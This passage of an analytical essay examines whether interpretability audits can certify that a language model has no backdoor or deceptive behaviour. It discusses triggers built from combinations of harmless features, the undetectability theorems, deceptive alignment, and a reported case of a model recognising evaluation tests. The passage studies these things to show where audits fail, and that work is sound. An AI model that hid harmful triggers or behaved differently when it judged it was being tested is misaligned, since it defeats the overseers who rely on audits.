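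One objection is that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't store as a separate item. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a long search found better positions after it. The preference is visible, but the reasons for it may not exist in any part smaller than the whole system. Smith calls this tacit representation, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Smith uses chess only as a clear example, and would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. Similarly, an animal's habits can add up to an effective way of leaving offspring, although the animal has no such goal in mind. A model might mislead people through a thousand separate habits, and a reviewer looking for a deception feature would find nothing.

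Smith also doubts that a longer list is always more complete. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A large dictionary may learn nine entries, one for each coloured shape, instead of the six features the model uses. A large enough dictionary could learn one entry for every training example. An entry for red triangles would expose a trigger made of "red" and "triangle", but the dictionary would learn that entry only if red triangles appeared in its training data.

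Dictionaries have also left out a good deal in practice. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when one layer's activations were replaced with the reconstruction from a leading sparse autoencoder, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer dictionaries may do better. But Bushnaq also noted that a dictionary containing half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might raise the prediction error only slightly, so a good score would not show that the dictionary was complete.

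The best reply to Smith is to list neurons instead of features, because a model has a known number of them and nobody has to guess how long the list should be. People would still need to be able to interpret the neurons, and Cammarata is much more hopeful about this than he used to be. In a project he started at OpenAI, published in 2023, the most generous measure counted about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable. In his 2026 audits of a newer model, only about 2 to 4 per cent of neuron poles remained unexplained. The figures come from different models and tests, so they don't measure progress exactly, but the change is large.

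Work by Shone and Dunlap partly answers the point about tacit knowledge. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread across many neurons and still have readable parts.

If a model has a million neurons, 2 to 4 per cent of its two million poles is still 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained items.

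Larger models may also be harder to review because they can use more neurons on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to predict text almost as well as it does with all of them. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest, which makes about 8,000 times as many possible triples.

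Listing neurons also has a problem that better tools won't remove. A chess program's machine instructions are a complete list too, and each one is harmless and easy to explain, but nobody can tell how the program evaluates a move by reading them one at a time. Listing neurons makes the list complete, but it moves everything that Smith calls tacit into the way the parts combine, so the argument depends even more on the premise that harmless parts can't combine into harm.

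### Does the reviewer judge each feature correctly?

Some features may have no meaning that a reviewer could judge in isolation. Smith gives the example of a variable that counts how many times an internal procedure has run. The variable corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so the texts on which it is active would show no pattern. Whether it is harmless depends on the procedure.

Examples can also mislead reviewers about what a feature does. Smith studied features that a small language model used to distinguish singular from plural nouns. The examples that activated these features most strongly across the whole dataset suggested that many of the features had a narrower function. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A reviewer who read only typical examples could easily miss the response to tornadoes.

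Mistakes of this kind create extra work but don't necessarily make the review useless. Suppose a model has 30 million features and the reviewer wrongly flags one harmless feature in 1,000. She then has about 30,000 false alarms to investigate. If she also approves one harmful feature in 100, she still has a 99 per cent chance of catching a behaviour that depends on a single harmful feature. A second, independent review would improve those odds. But greater accuracy or a second review wouldn't help with the coding assistant, because the reviewer is right to label Portuguese, calendar code and hospitals as harmless.

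### Three claims about combinations

The coding assistant shows that harmless features can combine into harm. A reviewer therefore needs to replace the premise that they can't with a claim she can check. The claim could cover single features, combinations of up to $k$ features, or every circuit in the network.

To compare these, let $x_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 if it isn't. Any measure of harm that depends on which features are active can be written as

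$$h(x) = \sum_S c_S \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of features, and $c_S$ is the harm that appears only when the whole set is active. For the coding assistant, $c_S$ is 1 for the set of Portuguese, calendar code and hospital, and 0 for every other set. If no feature causes harm by itself, $c_S$ is zero for every set of one feature. If no combination of up to $k$ features causes harm, $c_S$ is zero for every set of up to $k$ features. In both cases, $c_S$ can still take any value for larger sets.

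The table assumes a million features, with at most 100 active at a time.

| Claim | Sets to rule out | Triggers still possible |
|---|---|---|
| No single feature causes harm | 10⁶ | Order 2 and above |
| No combination of up to 3 features does | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | Order 4 and above |
| No combination of up to 5 features does | 8 × 10²⁷ | Order 6 and above |
| No circuit does, whatever its order | about 10⁴⁴² | None |

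Checking single features would be enough if their effects simply added up. Suppose harm occurs when a score reaches 1 and no feature adds more than 0.005 to it. With 100 features active, the score can't exceed 0.5, so the model is safe. But 100 features also form 4,950 pairs, and if each pair could add a further 0.001, the pairs alone could bring the score to 4.95. A reviewer would therefore need a tight limit on interactions among pairs, triples and all larger groups. Ma and colleagues found some interaction in all 57 cases they measured in real language models.

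A claim up to order $k$ is still worth having against accidents, though not against an attacker who knows $k$.

For the claim about every circuit, the reviewer would analyse the weights instead of testing 10⁴⁴² sets. She must then decide whether she is claiming that the model has no circuit that could cause harm or that no input causes harm. For example, a network might do harm exactly when its input satisfies a 3-SAT formula with 10,000 clauses. She could explain every neuron and draw the whole circuit correctly, but deciding whether any input causes harm would still be an NP-complete problem. She can avoid that problem by rejecting every model with a circuit that leads to harm, but she will also reject some models in which no input can activate that circuit.

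Elhage and colleagues' careful version of the claim is that no deceptive feature takes part in certain specified circuits. It covers only those circuits, so the reviewer has to specify them in advance and include the one that causes the harm. Read's formula shows how this could fail even with a complete list, since none of its gates computes the trigger's AND.

### What the undetectability theorems add

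The white-box theorems on undetectable backdoors limit what a reviewer can find, however clever she is. The arguments so far leave open the possibility that a sufficiently clever reviewer could find the right circuit.

Let $h$ be a clean model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and let $A$ be an audit that ends in a pass or a fail. Suppose the audit passes clean models with probability $1 - a$, so $a$ is its false-alarm rate. If no audit of this kind can tell the two sorts of model apart with an advantage above $\varepsilon$, the two pass rates differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Therefore

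$$\Pr[A(\tilde h) = \text{pass}] \ \ge\ \Pr[A(h) = \text{pass}] - \varepsilon \ =\ 1 - a - \varepsilon$$

If the audit wrongly rejects a share $a$ of clean models, it catches at most a share $a + \varepsilon$ of backdoored models, where $\varepsilon$ is small.

For example, suppose an audit rejects 5 per cent of clean models and $\varepsilon$ is 3 per cent, which is the bound of Bogdanov and colleagues for a million inputs and 1,000 values, leaving out logarithmic factors. The audit then passes at least 92 per cent of backdoored models. If one contractor in 100 plants a backdoor, the chance that a model has one is 1 per cent before the audit. After a pass it is still at least

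$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.92}{0.01 \times 0.92 + 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 0.97\%$$

An audit with the same false-alarm rate that caught 90 per cent of backdoors would have reduced the chance to about 0.1 per cent.

The reviewer may train a feature dictionary, label its entries, trace circuits and have a committee review the results, but all of this is a calculation that starts from the model, and no such calculation can make two sources of models easier to tell apart than they already are. Adding more tests doesn't help either. If the reviewer runs 20 independent tests that each reject 5 per cent of clean models, and requires a model to pass them all, only 36 per cent of clean models will pass, along with at least 33 per cent of backdoored ones.

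The inequality applies to all audits if undetectability is statistical, even to an audit that used a perfect feature dictionary, if one existed. Under computational undetectability, it applies only to efficient audits, which include any audit a company could realistically run.

In the statistical case, honest models of the kind that Bogdanov and colleagues study also contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, so a safety claim that a model has no such pair would be false for them too. The important difference is that somebody knows such a pair for the backdoored model. A reviewer might discover this by searching the contractor's laptop, but not by examining the weights.

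### Limits of the result

The inequality can be used only with a theorem that supplies $\varepsilon$, and no existing theorem does this for an ordinary trained language model such as the coding assistant. Outside obfuscated models, the proven white-box backdoors also give their owners adversarial examples rather than control over a combination of meaningful features. A reviewer who favours listing features could fairly add that her method was never meant for a frozen layer of random numbers, because such a layer has no learned features to list.

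The theorems refute the general principle that anyone with all the weights and enough patience can rule out a planted weakness. Anyone who claims that it holds for language models needs to identify what about them makes it true. The readability of trained neurons may be part of the explanation.

An audit can also avoid the inequality's limit by rejecting a whole class of models. If a buyer refuses every network with a frozen random first layer, then $a$ is 1 for that class and the inequality no longer limits how many backdoored models she catches. She also loses the honest models in the class. That loss is small for obfuscated networks, since few buyers want one, but it could be too large for a design that most of the industry used.

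Access to training is another way to remove the limit. If the buyer supplies the random seed for the first layer, she can recompute that layer and compare it with the one she received. Her audit then uses both the model and the seed, and the theorem does not guarantee that honest and backdoored pairs of model and seed look alike.

### Could training produce such a trigger without an attacker?

A record showing that the random numbers were honest does not help if nobody cheated and the harmful behaviour came from training itself. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, a hypothetical case in which an AI system learns to cooperate when subtle cues suggest it is in training and stops cooperating when those cues are missing. In the analogy, the clean function is a fully cooperative model, the backdoored function is the deceptive one, and the trigger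 is an input on which it stops cooperating. Such inputs are rare in training but may be common afterwards.

There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce the coding assistant's trigger. If Portuguese date-handling code for hospitals never appears in the training data, the model's answers to such requests don't affect its training, so training neither rewards a security hole there nor removes one. The model's behaviour on these requests will depend on what it learned elsewhere, and a model that writes sound code for Portuguese banks will probably do so for hospitals too. A deceptive model would differ because it would already have an aim that conflicts with its developers' wishes. The trigger would only determine when it acted on that aim, and could be a conjunction of order 2, such as "this is not a test" and "this is a good opportunity".

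Some evidence suggests that training can create switches that nobody intended. Developers use unlearning to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the unlearning that generalised appeared to work through backdoor-like mechanisms. These switches suppress an ability and don't cause harm by themselves, but the developers had meant to remove the knowledge.

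Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, is another example. Nanda recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it scored zero per cent for misalignment in Anthropic's tests because it could tell that they were tests. The researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. Subtracting the difference seemed to stop the model from recognising the tests, so they could measure its behaviour again. This shows that a model can learn to treat tests differently without an attacker, but it doesn't show that this model had a hidden aim.

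Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with backdoors is flawed, because a deceptive model's trigger comes from the architecture and the training data, not from chance as in their game. Defences that relearn the function therefore look less promising against deceptive models than in the game. If training produced one deceptive model, a second model trained in a similar way might be deceptive too, and the two would then agree on the inputs where the defender needs them to differ.

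Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about a mechanistic defence, which would detect the process by which a model concludes that it is in training. Such a defence could work without a random trigger, but they have few examples, and the process would have to be recognisable.

They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like cryptographic obfuscation, but find it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in the informal sense that people struggle to understand it. In that case, no theorem guarantees that clean and deceptive models look alike, so there is no $\varepsilon$ to put into the audit inequality. Better tools can overcome informal obfuscation, and if Cammarata is right about neurons, they have already overcome some of it.

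A reviewer may also be able to study the entire training process, including the data. Christiano and colleagues suggest this might be enough to detect the trigger despite any obfuscation. The training record might help the defender in the same way the full key would in their impossibility proof. They call for research on versions of the game in which the defender knows more about how the function was made. However, a large model's training record is enormous, and a reviewer would still have to recognise the relevant part.

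### Where the interpretability teams stand

Smith also co-wrote the December 2025 statement in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Smith and the other authors recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

Nanda, a co-author, was blunter in his talk. He described trying to "fully reverse engineer the model so we can say for sure there's no deception" as a narrow theory of change. Introducing an interview with him, the podcast host Robert Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead", because Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

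Nanda still sees a use for feature dictionaries. His team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found them good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. A dictionary can therefore help a reviewer find possible problems, even if it can't certify that a model is safe.

Anthropic's position is similar, though Lindsey puts it less starkly. In December 2026 he said the team had historically focused mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models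 at solving problems this way, so a model's answers and written reasoning may reveal less than they used to. The team therefore wants to monitor activations directly.

Both teams would still have work to do on the coding assistant, but mostly after somebody had caught it misbehaving. Nanda gives almost the same case as an example of a tractable problem. A model puts a serious security hole in important monitoring code, and researchers must find out whether it was confused or had another reason.
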